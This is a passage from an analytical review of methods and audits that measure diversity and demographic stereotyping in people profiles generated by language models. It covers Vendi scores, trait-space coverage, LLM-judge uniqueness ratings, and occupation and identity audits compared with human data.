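Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

If all the texts are identical the score is 1, and if no two have anything in common it is n.

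Two sets of profiles can have the same mean cosine distance but different Vendi scores. Suppose a set of 100 profiles has 50 copies of one person and 50 copies of another, with a similarity of zero between the two people. Its mean distance is about 0.505, and its Vendi score is 2. If a second set has 100 different people, with a distance of 0.505 between every two of them, its Vendi score is about 20.

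Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures of this kind. They built sets of 10,000 items that differed in the number of topics, how evenly the items were spread across topics, or how unrelated the topics were, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. On sentences from Wikipedia, the average rank correlation was 0.88 for the best measure, which is based on a network of the embeddings, and 0.77 for the Vendi score. For mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, the correlation was only about half as high as on artificial data. Su and colleagues advise against using it, although it did better with some other embedding models. They tested only sentences, so the measures could compare differently on profiles, which are usually longer.

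Embeddings don't always capture the kind of difference that matters. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, asked 11 people whether pairs of chatbot answers were meaningfully different. Over 105 pairs, embedding distance had a correlation of about 0.8 with the majority's judgment, compared with 0.65 for a measure of vocabulary. The correlation for embeddings is good but leaves room for mistakes, and writing style or incidental detail can shift a profile's embedding. In one test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 answered in the role of random characters. The determinant of the covariance matrix, another measure of spread, was high partly because the answers mentioned irrelevant facts about the characters, such as their pets.

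None of these measures uses group labels, so they can't detect stereotyping. They are better suited to measuring how similar profiles within a group are, provided the researcher calculates them separately for each group and has comparable text from real members of that group.

### Variety of vocabulary

Lexical diversity is the variety of words in a text. Its simplest measure is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number. In *When AI Writes Personas*, Sethi, Salminen and colleagues (2025) calculated this ratio and ten other measures for 600 descriptions of people written by five models. Of two descriptions of people with alcohol addiction, the repetitive one had a ratio of 0.59 and the more varied one had a ratio of 0.82.

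Longer texts tend to have lower ratios because words recur. Sethi and colleagues therefore set a limit of 120 words when comparing models, and included measures that correct for length. They found that the descriptions had a rich vocabulary and that the person's age, gender and country made almost no difference to it. They conclude that the profiles show no significant demographic bias.

This conclusion is too broad. The measures score each description separately, so 100 copies of the better description would each score 0.82. A model could also use equally rich vocabulary to describe women as nurses and men as engineers. The study shows only that the models didn't write noticeably plainer descriptions for some groups than for others, which is a narrower kind of fairness.

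A word-based measure can also compare texts with each other. Wang and colleagues calculated the share of words and two-word phrases in each answer that appeared in fewer than 5% of the other answers. GPT-4 matched the human level only at a temperature of 1.4, where it was writing gibberish, so a high score on word variety means little unless the text makes sense. On their other three measures of variety, GPT-4 stayed below people even at that temperature.

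### Spread of answers in a trait space

Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, avoid measuring text by giving each profile a questionnaire. One of their questionnaires concerns elderly villagers in rural Japan in 2010, and covers community ties, use of technology and attachment to tradition. A language model answers on a five-point scale in the role of each profile, and averaging the answers on each topic turns the profile into a point in a space with, usually, two or three dimensions. Paglieri and colleagues then calculate six measures of how the points fill the space:

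- Coverage is the share of the space that lies within a certain distance of at least one profile. They estimate it with 10,000 random points. To set the distance, they find how large it must be for an evenly spread set of the same size to cover 99% of the space.
- Convex hull volume is the volume of the smallest shape without dents that contains all the profiles.
- Dispersion is the radius of the largest empty region, so lower is better.
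- Nearest-pair distance is the distance between the two most similar profiles.
- Mean pairwise distance is the average over all pairs.
- Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the profiles are from an ideal, evenly spread set.

A made-up example shows why they use several measures. Suppose two sets of 25 profiles are scored from 1 to 5 on two traits. The first set has one profile at every pair of whole-number scores, forming an even grid. In the second, all the profiles are at the four corners of that grid, in groups of six or seven.

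| Measure | Even grid | Corners only |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull (area) | 16 | 16 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 2.65 | 3.55 |
| Nearest-pair distance | 1 | 0 |
| Dispersion (radius) | 0.71 | 2.83 |
| Area within 1 of a profile | 100% | 20% |

The set with only four kinds of people scores the same on convex hull and higher on mean distance. The other three measures reveal its gaps and duplicates. Nearest-pair distance depends on a single pair, so one accidental duplicate among 1,000 varied profiles reduces it to zero. Paglieri and colleagues found it to be the noisiest of the six measures.

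These measures depend on which traits the questionnaire covers and on a model's ability to play each person. They also don't use group labels. If the young people filled the left half of the grid and the old people the right half, every number in the table would be the same as if the ages were mixed.

The names of the measures also cause confusion. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) uses "dispersion" for the nearest-pair distance, where higher is better. Wang and colleagues use "coverage" for the number of distinct answers a model gives, and measure it with the Vendi score among other statistics. *DeepPersona* uses "coverage" for the average number of attributes in a profile, which does not measure how much of a population the profiles represent.

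### Ratings by a language model

*DeepPersona* also includes a uniqueness score. GPT-4o read one profile at a time and rated it from 1 ("very generic") to 5 ("highly unique") for how distinctive it seemed compared with common human profiles. The paper reports that its profiles scored 44% higher than OpenCharacter's. It infers that its method gives more diverse identities, "thereby mitigating stereotype bias," but a higher uniqueness score doesn't establish either claim.

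An average of individual scores can measure diversity only if each score takes the rest of the set into account. GPT-4o scores each profile without seeing the others. If it gives a 5, the highest possible score, to a profile of a retired judge who keeps bees on the roof of a hotel in Lisbon, then a set of 100 copies of that profile also averages 5, although the profile is no longer rare within the set. Entropy is an average that does take the rest of the set into account. It can be written as Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ), where pᵢ is the fraction of the set with value i, and log₂(1/pᵢ) is large when few members share that value. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) describes diversity as roughly the average rarity of a community's members.

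Longer profiles may score higher on uniqueness simply because they contain more details. If each of ten independent details is true of half the population, about one person in 1,000 has all ten. With 50 such details, the figure is less than one in a quadrillion, so even the most ordinary person is unique. *DeepPersona* compares three collections, which rank in the same order on uniqueness and number of attributes. We would expect this if length drives the score, but three collections are too few to settle it.

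Some judges also favor length for its own sake. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested this with padded answers and found that three models preferred them, Claude slightly preferred the shorter versions, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. So GPT-4o probably didn't reward padding, but the extra material in a long profile is usually new information about the person, which a neutral judge could still count as distinctive. Scoring profiles of equal length would separate the two explanations.

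A distinctive profile can also be stereotyped. In the set where all 50 women are nurses, one might train falcons, another repair church organs, and a third collect shipwreck maps. Each profile might deserve a 5, but gender would still predict occupation perfectly. The stereotype could also be subtler, as it would be if a model gave every Asian American character a demanding immigrant father but made each father memorable in a different way. Detecting these patterns requires comparing groups, which a judge that reads one profile at a time can't do.

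Another problem is that uniqueness scores depend on which profiles the judge treats as common. If it treats an American software engineer as typical, it may rate a farmer in Bihar as highly unique, even though there are far more farmers in Bihar than software engineers in America. *DeepPersona* compares its scores with those of two other generated collections, not with scores for real people, so the comparison doesn't show what average score a realistic set should have.

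To count attributes, the researchers had GPT-4o extract those it could find in each profile. It found about 51 in profiles built from roughly 200, because it merged some and overlooked others. The count measures only how detailed a profile is, not whether its values are accurate or differ from those in other profiles.

Language models can judge differences better when they compare two texts and are told what kind of difference to look for. Jain and colleagues gave three models a definition suited to each task, such as different plots for a story, and asked whether two answers differed. The models' answers had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94 with people's majority judgment overall. For creative writing, the task most like writing profiles, the correlation ranged from 0.67 to 0.87, compared with 0.79 for embedding distance, but this was measured on only 15 pairs. A set of 100 profiles has 4,950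 pairs, few enough for a model to judge them all.

### Diversity for a purpose

No set can be diverse in every respect, so someone must choose the differences that matter. Rios-Sialer builds this choice into a formal framework. The people affected by a system, or those evaluating it, first choose "structures," meaning features that a text can have. Each structure has a scoring function αᵢ that gives any text x a score from 0 to 1. The default for a structure is its average score, written ⟨αᵢ⟩, over all the texts that a model might produce from a given prompt. With k structures, the deviance of a text is its typical distance from the defaults:

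deviance(x) = √( (1/k) Σ (αᵢ(x) − ⟨αᵢ⟩)² )

It is a sign of homogenization when a few structures dominate the rest, which lowers the entropy of the structures' shares, or when the texts cluster around the default, which brings both the average deviance and its variance close to zero.

As a demonstration, Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for short love stories about a nurse, and had three other models score 201 stories for each version of the prompt on four structures. With no further instructions, the average scores were 0.02 for a male nurse, 0.73 for a female nurse, 0.99 for a different-sex couple and 0 for a same-sex couple. The nurse was almost always called Sarah. When the story had to begin with a nurse and "his partner," the same-sex score rose to 0.20, while with "her partner" it was 0.01. The model evidently linked male nurses with same-sex relationships, which counting genders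 or relationships separately would not have revealed.

The framework's entropy measure can make stories seem more diverse than they are, because each story counts toward two of the four structures. If every story had a female nurse in a different-sex couple, the effective number of structures would still be 2. The unprompted stories score 2.1, so by this measure they have almost no diversity. Calculating entropy separately for gender and for relationships would avoid the problem.

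The results also depend on which structures are chosen. The same stories might vary a good deal in plot or setting, which none of the four structures covers. Rios-Sialer writes that "not all homogenization is bad," giving the example of a model whose outputs are all free of toxic language. Jain and colleagues similarly argue that the right kind of variation depends on the task. Answers to a math problem can use different methods but should reach the same result, whereas several stories should differ in more than wording.

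The relevant measure depends on what the profiles are for. Paglieri and colleagues want to test products on rare users, whose unusual behavior may cause the worst failures, so they try to fill the trait space evenly. They argue that one can later sample from such a set to match a real population. Without that step, the set would be wrong for an opinion survey, because it gives rare combinations of views as much weight as common ones. A survey needs the right share of each attribute, the right associations between attributes, and realistic variety within each group. It also needs plenty of ordinary people, so a good set of survey profiles might have a fairly low average uniqueness score.

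## Audits of the people models invent when given few instructions

To find out what kinds of people a model writes by default, researchers ask it for many people, specify as little as possible, and count who appears. These audits repeatedly find fewer kinds of people than exist in real populations, but the kinds that appear differ from audit to audit. Models don't always default to the majority. Some write far too few White people, and some write mostly women when asked for chefs or engineers.

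### One gender per occupation

*Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) audited more than a million profiles written by four models. The prompt was "Generate a profile for:" followed by an occupation and the words "in the United States." Each profile had a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. For each of 41 occupations, GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral-medium each wrote 10,000 profiles, and DeepSeek V3.1 wrote 1,000. The researchers sent every request separately, so the gender of one person couldn't affect the gender of the next. They compared the results with official US labor statistics for 2023.

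An overall count of women and men could hide how little gender varied within each occupation. In the median occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every profile the same gender, GPT-4 gave 99% of profiles the same gender, and Gemini 89%. The average entropy of gender within an occupation was 0.15 bits for Mistral, the lowest of the four models, and 0.45 for Gemini, the highest, compared with 0.66 among real workers. These values correspond to splits of roughly 98–2, 91–9 and 83–17.

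The models usually gave an occupation the same majority gender as its real workforce. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, they gave it the opposite one, and in 20 of those 27 the model wrote mostly women. Women are 23% of American chefs but made up 59% to 100% of the chefs in the profiles, depending on the model. Gemini made 85% of software developers and 78% of engineers women, while the real figures are 20% and 15%. The researchers suggest that safety tuning overcorrects in some models. That is plausible, but they tested only finished models, so they can't separate the effect of tuning from that of the training text.

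Race varied more within occupations. Its average entropy was between 0.62 and 0.83 bits in three of the models, compared with 1.31 among real workers. Gemini's average of 1.26 was close to the real figure, but it still stereotyped some jobs almost completely, making 99.9% of its housekeepers and 96% of its cooks Hispanic.

### Which groups gain and which lose

On average across all occupations and models, White workers were underrepresented by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, while Hispanic workers were overrepresented by 17 points and Asian workers by 12.

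Black workers' share falls by fewer percentage points than White workers' share, but White workers remain the majority in most occupations, while Black workers nearly disappear. For an occupation in which about 11% of real workers are Black, the audit's main regression predicts a share below 1% in every model. Black workers appear mainly in a few stereotyped jobs, such as security guard and bus driver in GPT-4's profiles.

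The gain for Asian workers is concentrated in certain jobs. The Asian share of biologists was 87 percentage points too high in Mistral's profiles, and the Asian share of librarians was 82 points too high in DeepSeek's. Only the first of these fits a familiar stereotype. In an occupation with a typical share of Asian workers, GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek wrote slightly too few, and only Gemini wrote too many.

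Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, got very different people by starting from a personality test. The test has 24 yes-or-no questions, such as "Are you a talkative person?" They gave five models 826 sets of answers, one set at a time, and asked for a realistic biography of each person. The model also had to fill in the person's age, gender, sexual orientation, race, religion, occupation, politics and location. The prompt named no country. The table shows averages over ten runs.

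| Model | Women | Men | Non-binary | White | Conservative | Christian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 45% | 29% | 99% | 0.1% | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 9% | 0.1% | 89% | 0% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 9% | 3% | 62% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 78% | 0% | 99% | 43% | 61% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 33% | 76% |

All five models invented people who were 28 to 32 years old on average and mostly lived in large US cities such as Chicago, New York and San Francisco. They typically worked in fields like accounting, engineering, design and research. Amidei and colleagues found no Muslims or Jews among them. The shares barely changed from run to run, with standard deviations below 3 points, so chance in sampling does not explain these patterns.

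On race, these results look like the default to the majority that Dhingra calls erasure. GPT-4o made 99% of its people White, though Claude made 35% of its people Asian. In the occupation audit, by contrast, GPT-4 wrote far fewer White workers than there are. The two studies used different models and different prompts, so they can't show which explains the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4. The models shared no default on gender. One wrote only men, two wrote about 90% women, and GPT-4o made 29% of its people non-binary, many times the share in any national population.

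A model is therefore better described as having a few typical people for each kind of request than as having a "majority default". These people may come from the majority, a minority, or a stereotype that the request brings up. Theories of mode collapse fit this description, because the most probable person for a given prompt need not belong to the largest group in the population. Asking a model for more minorities could make some of its errors worse. For instance, Gemini would invent even more female engineers, although its profiles should include more male ones, and every model's profiles should include some Black ones.

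### Traits that bring a group with them

Amidei and colleagues also changed the test answers to see whether the demographics would change too. In one condition they set the six answers that measure psychoticism to the highest possible score. Psychologists associate this trait with aggression and antisocial behavior. The share of non-binary people rose from 29% to 89% in GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% in Claude. It stayed below 1% in the other three models, though in Llama 3.1 70B the share of men rose from 78% to 94%. Political views moved left in every model. In GPT-4o, for example, the share of progressives rose from 35% to 98%.

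The researchers know of no studies that link high psychoticism to being non-binary or LGBTQ+, and they worry that models portray these groups as disordered. A somewhat milder possible explanation is that GPT-4o connects being non-binary with rejecting convention more than with aggression. The questions cover whether the person would try dangerous drugs, thinks marriage is old-fashioned, or prefers their own way to the rules. One non-binary character that GPT-4o wrote in this condition is an honest, thoughtful freelance artist in Portland who considers marriage outdated. This connection would still be a stereotype, since it makes nearly every unconventional person non-binary. The condition is also artificial, because the original answers averaged only 0.85 out of 6 on this scale.

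Raising neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel low, had smaller effects. The share of women rose from 88% to 98% in Claude and from 22% to 30% in Llama 3.1 70B. Women score higher than men on neuroticism in many studies, so the direction of the change is realistic. But it's hard to say that Claude has learned the correlation correctly when 88% of its profiles were already women before the increase, and the researchers don't compare the size of the change with human data.

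*When LLMs Imagine People* looks for such connections without manipulating anything. The researchers had twelve models from OpenAI and Mistral write 10,000 profiles each, using a prompt for "20 diverse user profiles" with a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and main interest. They then calculated how strongly each of the first four attributes predicted each of the last four, using a version of Cramér's V in which a score above 1 means a very strong association.

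Averaged over the 16 pairs, GPT-4o had the lowest score, 0.68, and GPT-4.1 mini the highest, 0.97. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5, the newest large model, scored 0.95, while the much older GPT-3.5 scored 0.80. Ethnicity strongly predicted occupation, with an average score of 1.09 across the models, and gender strongly predicted interests, with an average of 1.01. Gender predicted education and social class much less strongly.

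The associations themselves also changed between model generations. Most models tended to give gay, lesbian and bisexual people creative and design jobs and rarely made them engineers. Mistral's smallest model put 24% of lesbians in healthcare. In OpenAI's models before GPT-5, about 10% of both gay and heterosexual people worked in computing. In the GPT-5 family, 22% of gay people, 17% of heterosexual people and 26% of bisexual people did. A list of stereotypes compiled for one model could therefore be out of date for its successor.

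Adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes and represent a range of backgrounds produced no significant reduction for any of the 16 pairs. The original prompt already asked for diverse people, so the extra instruction may have had little left to change. It also asked for variety in each attribute, which a model can provide without changing which attributes appear together.

### Filling in around a few facts

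Most people who generate profiles supply at least a few facts. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) tested what models add to them. They gave 12 models three statements by each of 150 fictional users. For example, a user might say that they are a software engineer in Seattle, went rock climbing and have a cat that spilled coffee. The six tasks were personal to the user, such as writing their dating profile or describing their home. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted 143,616 claims about the users from the responses and judged whether the three statements supported them.

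On average, 26% of the claims restated what the user had said and about a third were reasonable inferences. Another 10.5% relied on stereotypes about a group or occupation, and 31.1% had no basis. The combined share of stereotyped and baseless claims ranged from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B. One human annotator, who labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels, agreed with the judge on about 90% of them.

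In a personal assistant, all of these additions may be errors. Someone who asks for a fictional person wants the model to invent things, so the 31.1% isn't a failure rate for generated profiles. The stereotyped claims are more informative, because they show what models use when a detail is missing. They were most common, at 19.8%, when the model had to describe the user's home. For example, a software engineer would get a modern, functional apartment. For letters of recommendation the figure was 7.8%, but 40.4% of the claims were baseless, because such letters call for achievements the user had never mentioned.

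Models also stereotyped users less when the users defied common expectations. A third of the users fit expectations, such as a female nurse who does yoga. Another third defied them, such as a male kindergarten teacher who knits and lifts weights, and the rest were neutral. Stereotyped claims made up 7.6% of claims about users who defied expectations, compared with 12.0% for neutral users and only slightly more, 12.7%, for users who fit expectations. This suggests that fixing one or two unexpected attributes at the start might reduce stereotyping in the rest of a generated profile, although Sun and colleagues didn't test that.

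They also didn't count the ages, genders or ethnicities that models supplied, so their results can't show demographic skew. They don't report how often the same inventions recur, either. The baseless details they quote include warm lighting, comfortable seating and a few plants. If every home has these, the users will be alike even though no single detail is a stereotype.

### Which population to compare with

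Whether a group's share is too high or too low depends on the population used for comparison. Even official statistics can mislead if their categories differ from the models'. US labor statistics treat Hispanic ethnicity as separate from race, so they count a worker who is both Hispanic and White in both groups. The models, however, gave more than one label to fewer than 1% of their profiles.

This difference affects the main results of the occupation audit. The average shifts add up to −11 points, but they would add up to zero if every person belonged to exactly one of the four groups in both sources. If most of the overlap consists of workers counted as both Hispanic and White, the shortfall of White workers is still large but closer to 20 points than 31, and about a third of the reported shortfall comes from definitions. In an appendix, van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that the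 overlap consists largely of Hispanic workers who also report a race, but in the main text they call the models' single labels a "near-complete erasure of mixed-race identity." This is too strong, because the gap mostly reflects how two systems record the same people.

The statistics also lack figures for non-binary workers and for combined groups such as Black women, so the audit can't show whether models generate these groups in the right proportions.

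The right comparison population is harder to identify for the personality study. The 826 sets of answers came from GPT-4o, which had played students in an earlier experiment. Those roles were based on real Spanish students, 79% of them women, with an average age of about 19. GPT-3.5 and Claude come closest to the students' gender split, while the other three models write far too many men or non-binary people. If the standard is American adults, however, GPT-3.5 and Claude are badly skewed toward women. All five models get the students' age and country wrong, but the prompt specified neither. Amidei and colleagues instead judge the results by whether the people are mostly Western, educated and well-off. That is a reasonable test for a set meant to represent humanity, though a set of 826 men would be skewed by almost any standard.

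The answers may account for some of the sameness. Six of the questions check whether people present themselves as implausibly virtuous, such as by denying that they ever cheated at a game or took even a pin that belonged to someone else. The simulated students averaged 5.9 out of 6 on these questions. A model given 826 descriptions of scrupulously honest people may vary their lives less than it would if given real people's answers. The researchers recommend repeating the study with human data.

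The choice of reference depends on the purpose as well as the prompt. Labor statistics reflect past discrimination, as van der Linden and colleagues point out, so matching them isn't the same as being fair. A publisher illustrating careers for schoolchildren may want half of the engineers to be women, while a researcher simulating a survey of engineers needs about 15%. The same applies to pay. Across the 25 occupations with suitable data, American men earn a median of $7,592 a year more than women in the same job, but in three of the four models the median gap was zero. A zero gap would be welcome in a set of sample job offers but would make a simulated survey about pay inaccurate.

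Group shares are even harder to judge when the prompt asks for "diverse" people, because a model that follows it should depart from the population. *When LLMs Imagine People* avoids judging these shares and measures only associations between attributes. It shows that ethnicity and occupation are more strongly associated in GPT-5's profiles than in GPT-4o's, but it can't show which model is closer to reality because it lacks the same scores for real people.

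Researchers can deal with much of this by naming the intended population before they count and including it in the prompt. The occupation audit's prompt, for example, specifies workers "in the United States." Where the choice of population is debatable, researchers can compare the profiles with several populations and report which conclusions hold for all of them.

### What a count leaves out

A set of profiles can be skewed even when each one seems fine, so ratings of single profiles can't rule out stereotypes that appear only across the whole set. *Deus Ex Machina and Personas from Large Language Models* (Salminen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined 450 profiles of the kind that designers use to represent customers. It found skews in age, occupation and the problems people had (their "pain points"), and a strong tilt toward the United States. Yet readers judged the descriptions informative,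 believable, relatable and not stereotyped. The readers were four internal evaluators and five subject-matter experts, according to QCRI, the research institute in Qatar where one of the authors works. The experts saw slightly more stereotyping than the internal evaluators.

Sethi and colleagues reran the same code with GPT-4o. The resulting descriptions include a 49-year-old farmer who drinks because his life is isolated and exhausting, and a 22-year-old student who goes from fraternity parties to opioids. Both descriptions are believable, and both tell familiar stories. To know whether they are stereotypes, one would have to look at the explanations for addiction in the model's descriptions of other farmers and students, and compare them with the histories of real patients. Such a set should be compared with people who have addictions, not with the general public.

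The vocabulary metrics used by Sethi and colleagues don't capture this. The farmer's description scored low mainly because it repeats the word "farm." Sethi and colleagues found two statistically significant links between vocabulary and demographics, both with age, and dismissed them as extremely weak because the coefficients were small. But if the larger coefficient is per year of age, a description of a 70-year-old would score about 0.7 points, or nearly one standard deviation, lower than one of a 20-year-old. The cause could be that descriptions of older people are shorter, since this part of the study set no word limit. Sethi and colleagues caution that their result "does not posit the absence of bias."

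The large audits have a similar gap. Van der Linden and colleagues collected a biography and a list of motivations with every profile but analyzed only the gender, race and salary fields, so their audit can't show whether, for example, the Hispanic housekeepers all have the same life story. *When LLMs Imagine People* removes duplicate profiles before counting, which makes models easier to compare but discards direct evidence of repetition.

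The demographic counts also cover only models from 2025 or earlier, and providers have already withdrawn some of the versions that van der Linden and colleagues tested. Only Sun and colleagues tested models from 2026. The skews differ so much between models, and even between versions of one model, that the older percentages are a poor guide to what a current model will write. Anyone who plans to use a set of profiles would do better to count the demographic groups in that set.

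## Comparisons with what people write about themselves

Researchers compare what models write about a group with what the group's members write. This can test whether a model's life stories of Hispanic housekeepers, for example, resemble the ones Hispanic housekeepers would tell. Labor statistics can't show that, although they can show that a model makes too many housekeepers Hispanic. The models' writing consistently varies less than the people's. It is harder to establish that the models also describe people inaccurately, partly because researchers always tell the model which group to write about but often don't mention the group to the people.

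### Words that set a group apart

Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, introduced a way to find stereotypes without listing them in advance. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The prompts covered all 15 combinations of five racial or ethnic groups and three genders (men, women and non-binary people). Each model wrote 90 descriptions per combination, 2,700 in total.

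They then searched for words that were unusually common in the descriptions of each group, using log-odds with a correction for rare words. The baseline was White and male, the two identities that English writers tend to leave unmentioned. A word counted as distinctive of Asian women only if it was significantly more common in descriptions of them than in those of White people, and also more common than in those of men.

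The distinctive words for Asian women included "petite," "delicate" and "almond-shaped," and those for Latina women included "vibrant" and "curvaceous." "Hijab" was distinctive of Middle Eastern women and "resilience" of Black women. "Culture" and "heritage" marked several minorities, while the words for White people mostly described coloring, such as "blonde" and "freckles." Short stories showed a similar pattern. Martial arts were distinctive of stories about Asians. For the unmarked groups, the only distinctive words other than explicit descriptors were "town" and "shop."

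None of the words in the main lists is negative. Cheng and colleagues argue that praise can also stereotype people, and that words chosen to counter a stereotype can reinforce it. In GPT-3.5's descriptions, "independent" was distinctive only of women, especially Middle Eastern women, and "leader" and "powerful" were distinctive only of Black people. A writer who mentions independence only when describing women implies that readers might otherwise doubt that they are independent. The researchers suspect that developers' attempts to reduce bias produced these words, but OpenAI hadn't published enough about its methods for them to check.

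These lists come from comparing a model's texts with each other, not with what people write about themselves. Cheng and colleagues also compared the models' texts with ones that an earlier team had collected from Black and White Americans, who described themselves and also imagined being of another race. They counted how many words came from a list of stereotypes that psychologists had compiled. Both models used such words more often than people did.

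This count shows that the models repeated a few flattering words, but it is a poor measure of how stereotyped a whole description is. The list includes "tall" and "athletic," which GPT-4 often applied to Black men. GPT-3.5 applied them to White men too, so its descriptions of White people contained more of the stereotypes about Black people than its descriptions of Black people did. Neither model used the harshest words on the list, such as "lazy" and "violent," while the human writers used a wider range of its words. Cheng and colleagues present this limitation as a reason to look for distinctive words instead.

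### Which groups come out most alike

Psychologists have found that people tend to see low-status groups as more alike than high-status groups, and that members of low-status groups sometimes see their own group this way too. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, tested whether ChatGPT also portrays low-status groups as more alike. They had the July 2023 version write 52,000 texts of about 30 words each, 500 for every combination of eight groups (men and women of four races or ethnicities) and 13 formats, such as biographies, funny stories and social media profiles. They then calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of texts written from the same prompt.

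Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations. The gap was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. All three gaps appeared with each of the seven ways Lee and colleagues computed embeddings. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.04 standard deviations, and for Asian and White Americans the direction of this difference depended on the embedding model.

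The paper overstates the precision of these numbers because it treats each pair of texts as an independent observation. Five hundred texts form 124,750 pairs, but each text appears in 499 of them. Still, with 13,000 texts for each racial group, a gap of a third of a standard deviation is unlikely to be due to chance.

ChatGPT's texts about minority characters were more alike partly because more of them were about hardship. The two most similar stories about African American men both begin "In a world divided by prejudice, he." But the shared topic doesn't explain all of the sameness, because the minority texts were still more alike when Lee and colleagues looked only at texts about hardship, and again when they looked only at the rest.

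The study included no human-written texts, so it can show only that ChatGPT's texts about some groups were less varied than its texts about others. It leaves open whether the texts about White Americans were as varied as real lives, and whether short texts by real members of these groups would show similar gaps in variety.

### An experiment with members and outsiders

Wang and colleagues ran the largest comparison with people, recruiting 3,200 Americans through an online research platform. For each of 16 identities, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. Four models also gave 100 answers for each identity, after being told to speak from the perspective of, for example, "a Black woman living in America."

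The identities were:

- Black, White and Asian people
- men, women and non-binary people
- Black men, Black women, White men and White women
- baby boomers, millennials and members of Generation Z
- people with attention deficit disorder, people with impaired vision and people without disabilities

The researchers asked nine questions and compared the models' answers with human answers on six of them. One of the six asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Two asked for political opinions on topics where the groups tend to differ. Three were labeling or rewriting tasks, such as explaining whether a message is toxic, and covered only race and gender. The three questions without a human comparison tested whether naming an identity makes a model's answers more varied.

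Wang and colleagues used six measures of distance to test whether a model sounded more like members or outsiders. One measure takes each of the model's answers, finds its distance to the closest member's answer and to the closest outsider's answer, and compares the averages. With four models, this gives 24 comparisons per identity on the first question and 48 on the two political questions. If members and outsiders answered alike, the model should be significantly closer to outsiders by chance in fewer than one comparison in 24.

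On the question about life in America, the models' answers were significantly closer to those of outsiders in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the political questions, they were closer to outsiders' answers in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. The effect did not appear in the labeling and rewriting tasks, because identity hardly affected the answers.

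The researchers suggest that models sound like outsiders when outsiders write most of the text that names a group. This is a guess about the training data, but it fits these five identities better than the idea that models mainly absorbed prejudice against minorities. In that case, one would expect Black and Asian people on the list and not White people.

Whether a model's answers resemble those of members or outsiders also matters little where the two hardly differ, and in many cases they didn't differ significantly. The differences were clearer for Black people and Black women, but neither is among the five groups.

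Some participants may also have used a chatbot. One of the researchers read eight sets of 100 answers and marked those that seemed to come from a language model. For women, the researcher marked none of the members' answers and eight of the outsiders'. For non-binary people the numbers were two and six, and for men they were five and none. The researchers kept these answers in the data. Eight answers in 100 would barely change an average over all pairs, but they could affect the two measures that use the closest match, since an answer written by ChatGPT may well be the closest match for many of GPT-4's. This would make the models seem more like outsiders for women and non-binary people, two of the five identities.

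### How much less the models varied

The finding on variety is much more consistent. All four models gave less varied answers than members did, on every question and by almost every measure. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, ranging for example from conservative to liberal, 100 answers by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically fell into only three.

In answers about being non-binary, the models repeatedly wrote about the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. The human participants described more complicated situations. One uses both "he" and "they", and another wrote about who other people think "qualifies" as non-binary.

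Part of the gap probably comes from the comparison itself. People placed their own answers in the five categories, while GPT-3.5 sorted all the models' answers. A hundred people will apply a scale less consistently than one model, which spreads out the human answers, but this can't explain the gap in the text-based measures. More importantly, the 100 women had different ages, jobs and hometowns, whereas the model was given the same short instruction 100 times. A prompt with more details about each woman might have produced more variety.

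For the last three questions, Wang and colleagues compared demographic identities with other ways of varying the prompt, including personality types, star signs and short character descriptions with details such as a cat named George. They used three examples of each kind and 33 answers per example. The character descriptions gave the widest range of answers in three of the four models, even though they didn't specify race or gender. However, GPT-4 often added details about its character to its answers, which inflated one of the measures. There were also no human answers to these questions, so we can't tell whether the added variety was realistic.

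All four models date from 2023, and two were small even then, with seven billion parameters each. Later work mostly supports the prediction by Wang and colleagues that newer models would have the same problem with variety. In the 2026 survey experiment by Skobelev and colleagues, three of the four chat models varied less than people until further training corrected this. The comparison with outsiders needs retesting, because none of the later studies described below had outsiders imitate anyone.

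### Racial markers in later models

In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) compared people with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5, which are newer than the models of 2023, though developers have since replaced them too. They asked 126 Americans six open questions, such as "Please describe yourself" and "Please describe your average day." They excluded 15 others because a detection tool flagged their answers as probably AI-written.

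Each model then answered the same questions in the role of each participant. The prompt gave race alone, race and age, race, age and gender, or a full profile that added occupation, nationality and relationship status. With 126 people, three models and four kinds of prompt, this made 1,512 profiles and 9,072 answers.

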